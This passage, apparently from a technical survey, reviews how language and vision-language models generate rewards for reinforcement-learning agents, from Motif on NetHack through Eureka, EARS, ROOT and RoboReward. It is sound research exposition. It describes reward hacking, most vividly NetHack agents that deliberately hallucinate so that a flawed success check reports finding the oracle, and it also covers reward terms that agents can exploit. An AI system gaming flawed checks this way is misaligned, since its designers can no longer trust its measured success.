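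Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, showed each pair of situations to the language model twice, reversing the order the second time, and discarded the pair if the model chose a different situation. Keeping such pairs as ties gave a worse reward model. A changed answer often meant that the language model was guessing, not that the two situations were equally good.

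### Motif on NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) applied the procedure to NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!", on 10% to 20% of its screens, and *Motif* used these messages as the descriptions.

To get a varied sample, the researchers trained ten agents on the game's score for a billion steps each and recorded 100 episodes from each agent every 100 million steps. They then drew 500,000 pairs of observations and gave the messages from each pair to the largest chat version of Llama 2. They prompted the model to choose the message more likely to bring progress, with killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as examples. The model gave no readable answer for about a tenth of the pairs. The researchers kept ties in the data.

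The reward model was a small network that read only the message. Klissarov and colleagues set all rewards below the median to zero, to reduce noise, and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. The second "You kill the newt!" therefore gave 1/8 as much reward as the first, and the third gave 1/27.

Agents trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards did best.

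A proxy reward can lead to higher true reward than training on the true reward itself, when that training fails to find the best policy. The agents trained on the score never found the best policy for it. They hurried down the stairs for the points and gold on each new level, and met dangerous monsters before they were strong enough to fight them. Agents trained on Motif's reward stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Agents trained on both rewards used the same fighting skills to go deeper, which shortened their lives but raised their scores. An agent trained on the true reward is therefore a good benchmark only if the training works well.

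Motif's reward also arrived earlier than the game's own. Some of its highest values went to messages such as "The door opens," which describe events that often lead to something valuable. Motif's reward helped most when the game's reward was rare. In two tasks, the game rewarded the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Without Motif's reward, agents never succeeded, even with an added bonus for novelty. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone made significant progress, and those trained on both rewards did better still.

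The score also differs somewhat from what most players want. It gives points for killing the player's pet, and agents trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed it 33.4% of the time, with large differences between training runs.

Changing the goal required only a new sentence in the prompt and a new set of labels. Compared with a prompt that named no goal, a prompt asking for gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, one asking for combat led to 150% more kills, and one asking to go down the dungeon led to only 17% more descents.

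### The hallucinated oracle

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character more than five levels down. The game gave a reward of 50 for reaching the oracle and nothing before that. Agents trained on both the game's reward and the reward model's succeeded about 30% of the time, even though they almost never left the first level. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

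The agents had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of steps, until they met a monster called a yellow mold. They killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game. The agents then approached a monster without attacking it and tried to survive until it happened to look like the oracle. The program that tests for success checks the character's appearance, so it marked the task complete.

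Agents trained only on the game's reward did not find this trick. With Motif's reward added, agents learned to survive and fight, and the game's reward then reinforced their use of those skills to hallucinate. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour produce bad behaviour when added together.

The immediate fault was that the game's success check counted successes during hallucination. When the researchers stopped counting these, agents trained on both rewards still found the real oracle, though less often. Slightly rewording the prompt, while keeping nearly the same meaning, also led agents to go down the dungeon to look for the oracle, even under the original check. The same rewording made no significant difference on the score task. A designer could not have predicted from reading the two prompts which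 one would lead to the trick.

### Labelling while the agent plays

Motif's sample came from agents trained on the game's score, even for tasks in which the agent was not supposed to use it. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* introduces ONI, a system that avoids this by labelling the agent's own experience during training. New messages go into a queue, and a separate server running Llama 3.1 labels as many as it can, newest first, while the agent keeps playing. The server labels at most about 0.04% of what the agent sees.

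The researchers tried three kinds of reward:

- a lookup table of messages that the language model had labelled helpful or unhelpful, with a reward of zero for any message not yet in the table;
- a small network that learned to predict these labels and so could judge new messages;
- a small network trained on comparisons, as in Motif.

All three used the division by repeated messages. Over five training runs per setting, the network trained on yes-or-no labels matched Motif on every task except the oracle task. Without any reward from the game, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. The network trained on comparisons did no better than the one trained on yes-or-no labels, although it could express degrees. The researchers suspect that comparisons would help more later in the game, where the messages are more varied. In the part they tested, even the lookup table came close.

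A reward that needs much less compute also did well. It represented each message as a sum of standard word vectors, measured the similarity to a written goal, and made a similar adjustment for repetition. Its agents matched or nearly matched those of Motif and ONI, but they failed completely without the adjustment. Much of the benefit on these tasks may therefore have come from discouraging repetition and from a rough measure of which words go with progress. The words did matter, since Klissarov and colleagues had found that giving every message the same reward was not competitive with Motif.

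The language model clearly did better than word vectors when a goal included a prohibition. The researchers trained some agents to collect gold without killing monsters and others to kill monsters without collecting gold. With the word-vector reward, the two groups behaved almost identically, since both goals mention gold and monsters. With ONI's reward, the first group concentrated on gold and the second on fighting.

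### Judging compared with acting

A language model that can judge which of two situations is better might also be able to choose actions itself. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. GPT-4o chose actions directly, using example solutions, the history of the episode and criticism of its own plans. Two smaller open models, Llama 3 and PaliGemma, compared pairs of observations, and agents trained on rewards derived from those comparisons. GPT-4o performed about as well as these agents only on the web tasks.

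The comparison favoured the agents, because they practised in each environment and GPT-4o did not. But the main advantage of supplying a reward is that it lets an agent practise. A language model can judge that an open drawer is better than a closed one even if it can't work out which arm movements will open it, as a policy must. The researchers found that the language models were poor at predicting the effects of actions. When a model had to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

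The study also trained agents on hand-designed rewards for the four environments. These agents averaged 86.3, while those trained on the models' comparisons averaged 89.93, on a scale that combines success rates with a normalised NetHack score. Klissarov and colleagues do not conclude that the comparisons make a better reward in general, since an expert can always add more knowledge to a hand-designed one. The second average also includes MetaWorld results obtained after the researchers gave PaliGemma extra training. Before that, agents succeeded in only 15% of attempts at one task, sweeping an object into a hole. About 100 captioned images of the task were enough for a large improvement.

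In Wordle, the learned reward almost perfectly matched the long-term value of each position under near-optimal play. When the researchers changed the meaning of the coloured hints, the language model's preferences became nearly unrelated to that value. As with the shuffled payoffs in the matrix games, the model did worse when a familiar game had unfamiliar rules.

### Robot rewards from comparisons

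Robots are a harder case because the language model receives their movements as lists of numbers. Many studies of preference learning avoid the cost of human labels by using a program that compares the total true rewards of two trajectories. Tu and colleagues replaced that program with GPT-4o-mini on MetaWorld tasks. At first, the model agreed with the program on only 58.2% of pairs, and the agents continued to perform poorly.

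Early in training, most pairs consist of two failures. In one pair from a button-pressing task, one arm drifted upwards and the other moved back and to the left. Anyone would struggle to say which was closer to pressing the button. Discarding the pairs on which the model changed its answer raised agreement to 64.8%, but the agents still did not achieve the goal.

Tu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write an imaginary trajectory that did better than the real ones, and added it to the training data as the preferred member of a pair. The trajectory didn't have to be physically possible, because only the reward model was trained on it. Agreement between GPT-4o-mini's labels and the program's rose to 72.3%, mainly because the agents improved and their trajectories became easier to tell apart. Agents trained with the full method succeeded about as often as those trained with the program's labels,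 or more often, even though more than a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's labels differed from the program's.

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) compared rewards from GPT-5-mini with an expert's hand-written reward for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to move at a commanded speed over flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. GPT-5-mini ranked the two trajectories in each pair separately for speed, stability and smoothness. A reward model was trained on these rankings to score each criterion, and the robot's reward at each step was the change in the weighted sum of the scores since the previous step.

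With 500 pairs and five training runs per method, the resulting robots followed the commanded speed on all four terrains as well as robots trained on the expert's reward, and better on some. An earlier method, LAPP, uses a single overall preference and normally adds it to a hand-written reward. Without the hand-written reward, it failed to produce a useful policy.

Chen and colleagues also compared the model's rankings with the expert's reward on 100 pairs. For each separate criterion, they used the matching part of the expert's formula.

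| Method of asking | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall answer | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP's prompt, one overall answer | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three separate answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three prompts, each asked several times | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

To give an overall ranking, the model must observe the behaviour correctly and weigh the criteria as the expert does. Asking a separate question about each criterion removes the need to weigh them, which accounts for some of the difference between the rows. The last two rows show a further gain, at least for speed and stability, from giving each criterion its own prompt and asking more than once.

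The main test, in which the method beat the expert's reward, was narrow. It measured speed but ignored the collisions, high joint forces and other faults that the expert's formula also penalises. The researchers did measure posture on flat ground, where the robots trained on GPT-5-mini's preferences stayed closer to upright. The method also still needed an expert's judgement. People chose the three criteria, which restate much of the expert's formula in words, and set the weights by hand, with more weight on smoothness for stairs and obstacles.

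### Where the preferences go wrong

A description of a situation can omit information needed to judge it. Motif's reward model, for example, takes only NetHack's on-screen messages as input, and at least 80% of screens have no message. When there is no message, the model cannot distinguish a screen where the player is nearly dead from one where the player is safe. A larger language model cannot fix this, because its input lacks the same information.

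At other times the prompt contains the information but the model fails to extract it. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) asked language models to compare lists of the grid positions an agent had visited. The better trajectory was the one that spent more steps at the goal. Several versions of Qwen2.5, with up to 32 billion parameters, did poorly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1 agreed with the true reward on all 100 test pairs. In a sample reply, it used a short program to help with the labelling.

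The sample may also miss situations that the agent later reaches. In the Motif experiments, Klissarov and colleagues removed pairs from the best-scoring episodes, or from both the best and the worst. Results barely changed while about 100,000 pairs remained, but they collapsed when the most severe cuts left only a few tens of thousands. These cuts reduced both the number of pairs and their variety, so the test cannot separate their effects. ONI's yes-or-no network performed about as well with 1% of its labels, which suggests that variety may matter more than number.

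Variety alone isn't enough, however. When ONI removed duplicate messages before drawing pairs for comparison, the agents failed to learn, probably because common messages, including the blank one, then appeared in too few pairs for the network to learn their value accurately. Errors on common messages do far more damage than errors on rare ones because the agent sees those messages all the time.

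A fixed sample also becomes outdated as the agent improves. In the 2024 study, Klissarov and colleagues tried using an instruction in the prompt instead of dividing the reward by message counts. They showed Llama 3 short sequences of NetHack observations and told it to avoid those with repetition. This worked about as well as counting when the model labelled new experience during training, but performance collapsed when the labels were collected in advance.

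A language model can choose a situation that only looks like progress. In one Motif example, Llama 2 chose a message that mentioned a staircase up and an orcish helmet over one about hitting solid stone. Its explanation was that the staircase might let the player go deeper and the helmet could help in fights. But a staircase up leads back towards the surface, and in the score task the agent had no action for using armour. Llama 2 also tended to choose longer messages, whatever they described.

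Dividing the reward for a message by how often it has appeared limits the damage from such mistakes, because a useless event soon brings little reward. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this division from Motif, agents looped endlessly, seeking weapons and armour they could not use.

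## Having the model write the reward as a program

Motif and ONI used a small network to apply a language model's judgement at every step. A short program can do this too. The designer gives the language model a description of the task and the variables the simulator exposes, such as the position of a robot's hand or the angle of a door. The model writes a function that calculates a reward from those variables. This function runs throughout training without further calls to the language model, and an engineer can read it, correct a line or change a weight.

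A reward program works on exact numbers, so nobody has to translate episodes into words. However, it can only use variables that the environment provides, so it suits goals like "raise the cube by 30 centimetres" better than goals like "walk gracefully", which are hard to express in those variables.

### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the language model little freedom. Engineers wrote the terms of the reward in advance, and GPT-4 chose only their weights and targets. The reward had the form

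R = −(w₁·n(r₁) + w₂·n(r₂) + …)

Each r measures how far the robot is from a target, n turns that into a penalty that is zero at the target, and w is the penalty's weight. For the height of a robot dog's body, r is the current height minus the target height, which is low for "sit down" and high for "stand up".

GPT-4 first described the motion by completing a template in plain English, then turned the description into code that set the reward's weights and targets. At each moment, a planner searched for a sequence of actions with a high total reward, carried out the first action and planned again. This required no training, so a user could watch the robot right away and correct it in words. Four instructions were enough to make a simulated robot dog stand up and moonwalk.

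The system could solve about 90% of 17 tasks on the simulated dog and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. When GPT-4 had to combine ready-made skills, it could solve only 50% of them. The plain-English step helped considerably. Without it, for example, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for opening a drawer that didn't reward moving the hand towards the handle.

The templates also limited the system. Engineers had to write a new one for each type of robot, and the reward could not change partway through a task, for instance from approaching an object to lifting it.

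### Writing free-form code

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the template and let GPT-4 write the whole reward function in Python. The prompt described the simulator's objects as Python classes and listed useful mathematical functions. In some runs it also included a reward function that an expert had written for a different task. The system ran each new function and returned any error message to GPT-4 to fix, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero.

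Free-form code can divide a task into stages, with separate rewards for approaching, grasping and lifting a cube. GPT-4 separated the stages more clearly when the prompt included an expert's example. Without one, it tended to add all the rewards together, and the agents usually learned less well.

On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, agents trained on reward code written by GPT-4 roughly matched or beat agents trained on the experts' rewards in both success rate and speed of learning. The comparison slightly favoured the experts, because the researchers had tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards.

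GPT-4's reward code sometimes left out a term, with mixed results. In one reward for opening a door, it omitted the change in the door's position, and the agent learned poorly. In another, it omitted the last stage, holding the door steady. That agent learned faster than the one trained with the expert's reward, but it finished the task slightly differently. If holding the door steady mattered, the agent learned faster partly because its task was easier.

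A user can also watch the trained agent and ask for changes to the reward. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first draft of the reward had followed an expert's example. Weaker first drafts improved less. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, though they looked only at videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would. Comments can also clarify an ambiguous instruction. When GPT-4 was told to make a four-legged robot lie down, it wrote a reward that left the robot upside down, and one sentence from the user fixed this.

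### Eureka: write, train, revise

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the revision. Their system repeats the following steps:

1. Give GPT-4 the task description and the parts of the simulator's code that define its variables, without any existing reward.
2. Have GPT-4 write 16 reward functions.
3. Train an agent on each function that runs.
4. Rank the agents by a task score that people have supplied.
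5. Show GPT-4 the best function and a record of how each of its terms, and the task score, changed during training. Then ask for 16 new functions.

A record of each reward term's value during training helps to locate faults. If a term stays flat, for example, the agent isn't learning to improve it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the task score, without this record, results on nine standard robot tasks fell by 28.6% on average. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 functions gave better results than 32 first drafts.

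The researchers ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of up to 16 functions, so they could try up to 400 functions for one task. They compared the best one with a reward written by the researchers who had designed the task. The tests covered 29 tasks and ten simulated robots, including quadrupeds, a drone and pairs of robot hands.

The main reported result was that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29.

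Eureka's rewards also had an advantage because each had beaten many other candidates on the same task score that the researchers used for the final comparison, although they trained new agents for the final test. The study did not put the human-written rewards through such a search, but the training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards.

#### The true reward is still there

The task score in step 4 is a true reward. For the two-handed tasks it is either success or failure, which gives an agent little to learn from until it first succeeds. Eureka's functions guide the agent toward success, and Eureka uses the task score to choose which function to keep.

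The results therefore show that a language model can write a good training signal when a reliable measure of success already exists, but not that it can replace that measure. If the measure is flawed, the search will favour reward functions that exploit the flaw.

Ma and colleagues tested one case in which the task score did not measure something people cared about. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, replacing the automatic record with a person's written comments on its behaviour. Twenty people new to the project compared videos of this agent with videos of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but had a gait that looked safer and more stable.

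Starting from a human-written reward also helped. On the two-handed tasks the researchers selected for this test, Eureka's revisions of human-written rewards did better than both the originals and the rewards it wrote from scratch, even when the originals were poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward.

### When nobody can run the environment

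The search is impossible where test runs are dangerous or too expensive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied this case in 2026, using simulators only to check the results. Their three domains were pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each domain had two goals, each with its own formula as the true reward.

Gemini 3 wrote the rewards from three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the task and the available variables. The second added a realistic description of the goal, like one a careful official or doctor might write. The third instead added a very detailed description, which another language model wrote while looking at the true reward's code. This description explained how to weigh one aim against another, for example by stating how much extra critical illness was as bad as the strictest lockdown.

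The researchers scored each reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how similarly two rewards rank the same trajectories. The table gives averages over three runs for four of the six goals. The last two columns show the researchers' own method, EARS, described below.

| Goal | Code, realistic description | Code, detailed description | EARS, realistic description | EARS, detailed description |
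|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, light and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

More detail helped when the goal was simple. For average speed, code written without any description of the goal scored only 0.67. For the health risk of insulin treatment, code scored 0.16 without a description and 0.21 with the detailed one, a difference well within the variation between runs. For the harder traffic goal of balancing speed against safe distances, the realistic description led to a score of 0.27, better than the 0.17 from the detailed one.

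The insulin goal suggests why a long description can fail. The detailed version calls for "a non-linear transformation" of blood glucose that penalises distance from the target range, but it doesn't specify the curve. The true formula's penalty is lowest at about 139 milligrams per decilitre, and rises to about 25 for a low reading of 70 and about 18 for a high reading of 250. A programmer might reasonably use the squared distance from 139 instead, which would make the high reading 2.6 times as bad as the low one. Both formulas fit the description, but they rank the danger of the two readings in opposite order.

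#### Asking for comparisons instead of weights

EARS requires less from the language model. First, two copies of Gemini 3 hold a conversation, one playing a person affected by the decision and the other a facilitator. They produce a short list of things that matter and that the available variables can measure. The model then writes a small function for each and estimates the range of values the function could take over an episode.

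EARS then generates made-up trajectories by drawing a random value for each item from its range. Each is only a list of totals and may be physically impossible. Given the description of the goal, the language model picks the better of two such lists. The lists differ in at most two items to keep the comparison simple, and EARS uses the majority of three replies.

Suppose that the items are the percentage of people who are critically ill and the level of restrictions. The model prefers 2% ill at level 3 to 3% ill at level 1. If c is the cost of one percentage point of illness and s the cost of one level of restrictions, then

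2c + 3s < 3c + s, so c > 2s

The model also chooses 3% ill at level 1 over 2% ill at level 4. This gives 3c + s < 2c + 4s, so c < 3s. Two comparisons have now put the weight on one percentage point of illness between two and three times the weight on one level of restrictions, without anyone having to name a number. For each new comparison, EARS picks the pair on which the sets of weights that fit the earlier answers disagree most, and it ends with a set that fits all the answers.

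This helped most on the health goal for insulin, where the coefficient rose from below 0.3 to about 0.85. EARS didn't solve the harder traffic goal, where it scored 0.20 with the detailed description. With the realistic description, it did worse than the code Gemini 3 wrote directly. EARS also needs many more calls to the language model than a single request for code.

The choice of items mattered too. In a test where the true reward supplied the preferences, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin goals. When it used the simulator's raw variables instead of the items from the conversation, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had fitted the program that supplied the preferences to the same trajectories they used for scoring.

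### Faults that produce no error message

Running the code catches a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not a reward that calculates the wrong thing. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* lists mistakes such as a misread axis, a local measurement used as if it described the whole scene, and an extra reward that continues after the episode should have ended. Reward terms can also have the wrong sign or scale, or work against each other.

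The following function is meant to make a robot arm lift a cube. Distances are in metres, speed is in metres per second, and the simulator runs ten steps per second.

```python
def reward(cube, hand, hand_speed):
    lift  = cube[1]                      # height is cube[2]
    reach = -100 * distance(hand, cube)
    calm  = -10 * hand_speed
    return lift + reach + calm
```

The first line uses the wrong axis, so the agent gets more reward when the cube moves sideways. Even with the axis corrected, holding the cube 0.3 metres higher adds at most 0.3 × 50 = 15 over an episode of 50 steps. The last term subtracts 30 for moving the hand 0.3 metres, at any speed, because a slower movement takes more steps. The best policy is therefore to move the hand to the cube and stop there. Each term looks sensible alone, but the penalty for movement is too large and conflicts with the task.

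Similar faults appear in Ma and colleagues' example of how Eureka improves its code. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand. GPT-4's first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand got more reward for staying away. A revision corrected this by replacing the distance with a value that shrinks as the distance grows.

The revision also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but as printed, the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. It starts when the speed passes 0.5, where it is close to 1, and is below 0.01 at a speed of 1.5. An agent can therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty by spinning the object faster. A search that ranks functions by task score selects against such a term only if the term lowers the score.

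The review recommends checks that don't depend on training. One tests whether the reward ranks known successes above known failures. Another changes a single relevant fact, such as whether the object is inside the target area, and tests whether the reward moves in the right direction. The second check would catch both the wrong axis in the cube example and the reversed sign in Eureka's first version. Neither check is likely to reveal that the arm will stop at the cube. Finding that problem requires adding up the rewards over an episode or training an agent.

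### The cost of a search

A search can consume far more training than the final agent. Suppose that a language model writes 20 reward functions, that each needs a test of 10,000 steps, and that the agent with the best one then trains for 100,000 steps. The total is

20 × 10,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 steps

A learning curve for the final agent shows only the last 100,000 training steps. If another agent trains for 100,000 steps on a hand-written reward, the two methods appear to have used the same amount of training, although the first used three times as much. The review warns about this kind of comparison. A full count would also include the trial runs used to develop the hand-written reward, but few studies report how many there were.

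Real searches can use even more training, relative to the final run, than the one in the example. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 81 sets of reward terms per task. Each test lasted 3,000 training rounds and the final agent trained for 20,000, so the search used about twelve times as much training as one final run. Xie and colleagues needed between half an hour and ten hours to train a single agent, depending on the task.

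Several successors of Eureka try to reduce the training it requires. According to the review, ORSO gives less training to candidate rewards that are already doing badly, and CARD can revise a reward without training a new agent every time. LaRes reuses earlier experience by recalculating its rewards under the new function, which works because changing the reward doesn't alter what happened in the simulator.

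### Search methods in 2026

Eureka rewrites the whole reward function in each round, so a useful term can disappear. MLREF instead keeps terms in a shared pool, where the language model can add, delete or revise them. The reward is a weighted sum of terms from the pool. The weights depend partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely each term correlated with the task score during training. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

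Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and with RF-Agent, which organises earlier attempts as a tree. All three used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and similar amounts of training, and ranked candidates by a task score.

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised score, 7 tasks labelled locomotion | 2.135 | 2.625 | 3.288 |
| Average score, 10 manipulation tasks | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.708 |
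| Tasks with the best mean result, out of 17 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

MLREF has the best averages, but Eureka has the best result on more tasks. MLREF's clearest win in the first group was on the cabinet-opening task, where it scored 0.997 and RF-Agent scored 0.701. Its other three wins in that group were small compared with the variation between training runs.

When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF kept only 41% of its performance on average over three tasks, compared with 73% without the shared pool. On one of the tasks, removing a bottle cap, the switch to GPT-4o lowered the score from 0.987 to 0.041.

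The same tests showed a weakness in ranking candidates by short training runs. When the researchers removed parts of MLREF, the search often picked a reward that did well in the short training run but poorly in the long one. With many candidates, the top-ranked reward may have scored well by chance, or may help only at the start of training. The full version of MLREF avoided this problem on all three tasks.

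#### Replacing the task score with a critique

MLREF still requires a task score, and many goals don't have one. A robot dog rewarded for moving forward may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones. It scores well, but anyone watching can see that it isn't trotting.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a video model to give feedback on each candidate reward. The system trains an agent on the reward, films the agent from several angles, and has Gemini 3.1 Pro describe how the movement differs from the request. It stores every reward with its critique. Other language-model calls then choose an earlier reward to revise and decide what to change. Finally, the system picks the agent whose written critique best fits the request, without using a task score.

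The researchers compared ROOT with several earlier methods, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the code in every case. They checked the gaits with formulas based on the simulator's data, such as which feet touched the ground together. The figures below are percentages. The formulas differ between gaits, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Gait | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka | ROOT |
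|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog, trot | 9.8 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Robot dog, pace | 13.7 | 77.5 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Robot dog, canter | 1.4 | 67.8 | 0.8 | 70.5 |
| Four-legged "ant", sideways like a crab | 32.3 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 47.7 |
| Four-legged "ant", creeping like a spider | 35.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 35.5 |

Eureka's search did well on trotting and pacing but almost completely failed on the other three gaits, where Text2Reward did better. The search may have made Eureka's results worse because its score rewarded the wrong movement. ROOT was more consistent, though not always best. Results also varied widely between test runs for some methods, with a spread of 13.5 points for Text2Reward on the crab gait.

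These results come from one selected agent per method and gait, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the search were repeated. Each candidate required between 20 million and 98 million simulator steps. Sadikoglu and colleagues compared total training compute on two gaits, and ROOT used less than Eureka on both.

People who compared videos of the canter, crab and spider gaits preferred ROOT to the other methods in 51% to 63% of cases, depending on the gait, and 51% is barely better than chance. A panel of three vision-language models rated ROOT more favourably, with an average of 4.14 out of 5 over all seven tasks in the study, against 3.56 for the best competitor.

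The panel could also be badly wrong. It rated a robot dog's trot 3.94 out of 5, but the same trot scored zero based on the simulator's data. The dog had been trained with LAPP, the method based on overall preferences.

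## Scoring pictures and video of the agent

The panel that misjudged the robot dog's trot consisted of vision-language models. Researchers also use such models to supply the reward during training, mainly for real robots. A reward program can read a drawer's angle directly from a simulator, but with a real drawer someone has to fit a sensor, watch the robot or let a model judge the camera's pictures.

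Some vision-language models measure how well a picture matches a sentence, and that measurement can serve as the reward. Others write text, so a researcher can show them a video of an episode and ask for a score.

### Similarity between a picture and a written goal

The best-known model for matching pictures to sentences is OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures makes the lists similar when the caption fits the picture and dissimilar when it doesn't. If v is the sentence's list and z the picture's, both scaled to length 1, then

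similarity = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the sentence "the drawer is open" becomes (0.6, 0.8). A picture of a closed drawer becomes (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.6 to the sentence. A picture of a half-open drawer becomes (0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.96, and a picture of an open drawer becomes (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 1. An agent that receives the similarity as its reward gets more reward as it opens the drawer.

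*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes several versions of this idea. MineCLIP learned from Minecraft videos on the internet and compared video of the agent with the goal. RoboCLIP could use a video of one successful attempt as the goal instead of a sentence. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents using CLIP as the reward, without training CLIP on the task.

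Their experiments also showed that CLIP had trouble with spatial relations and with scenes unlike its training pictures. A picture also leaves out some physical facts. A robot hand beside a cup can look much like one gripping it, and a pose can look right while the robot is moving too fast to hold that pose. According to the review, the camera angle and the background can also change the score, so choosing them is part of designing the reward.

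Without further training, the similarity can be no better than chance at predicting which moment has the higher true reward. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) tested SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, on pairs of moments from a simulated robot-arm task. It picked the one with the higher true reward 47% of the time.

### Asking for a score on a whole video

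Lee and colleagues studied prompted video scores in their RoboReward project. They began in simulation, to find out what kind of score a model should give. For three robot-arm tasks, they trained a vision-language model to watch an episode and predict one of three rewards that the simulator had calculated:

- success, as 0 or 1;
- progress, as any number from 0 to 1;
- progress in five levels, from 1 to 5.

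Each version then provided the reward for further training a policy already trained on demonstrations. The policies improved nearly as fast with either progress reward as with the simulator's own success signal, but did much worse with the learned success reward.

The problem comes from predicting a binary reward, not from using one, since the simulator's signal was also 0 or 1. A likely reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success raises a binary reward from 0 to 1, but a five-level reward only from 4 to 5.

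Lee and colleagues also trained policies using the original model and reward models from several stages of training. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy on new episodes and the resulting policy's performance was 0.83. This is strong, but it comes from versions of one model on three tasks, so it is weaker evidence about how to choose between two unrelated models.

### Making failures out of successes

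For real robots, the researchers needed examples of failure, which are scarce. The largest public collection, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million episodes, nearly all of them successful demonstrations. A model trained only on these could learn to answer 5 every time.

Lee and colleagues therefore made examples of failure from the videos of success. In one method, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress on "place the pepper on the shelf", since the robot moved the pepper, and no progress on "clean the pot". Language models proposed the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejected those that didn't fit the proposed score. In the other method, they cut the video off before the robot finished the task.

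The RoboReward training set had 45,072 scored episodes. Some came from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score the results, and these included natural failures. RoboReward 4B and 8B are versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on this set.

The researchers retrained the smaller model without the artificial failures to see what those failures contributed. The table gives the mean absolute error on the five-level scale.

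| Training data for the 4B model | All test episodes | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training without the artificial failures made the model much worse overall than it was before training. It still did well on RoboArena, because the data still included natural failures from the robot used there. What it learned from one robot's failures didn't carry over to the other robots. However, the test set contains failures made by the same two methods, so the results probably exaggerate the value of the artificial failures.

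### Twenty-two models on 2,831 episodes

The test set covers 14 types of robot, and each model scored every episode from 1 to 5. For comparison, if all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2. The overall figure below gives equal weight to each of the 23 collections in the test.

| Model | Overall error | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
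| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |

The test may favour the top two models, RoboReward 8B and GPT-5 mini. RoboReward 8B was trained on the same kinds of artificial failure that the test uses. Training lowered its error by 0.227 overall, but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. GPT-5 mini checked the proposed scores before people made the final check, with its written reasons on the screen.

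The averages also conceal large differences between robots. These are five of the 23 collections:

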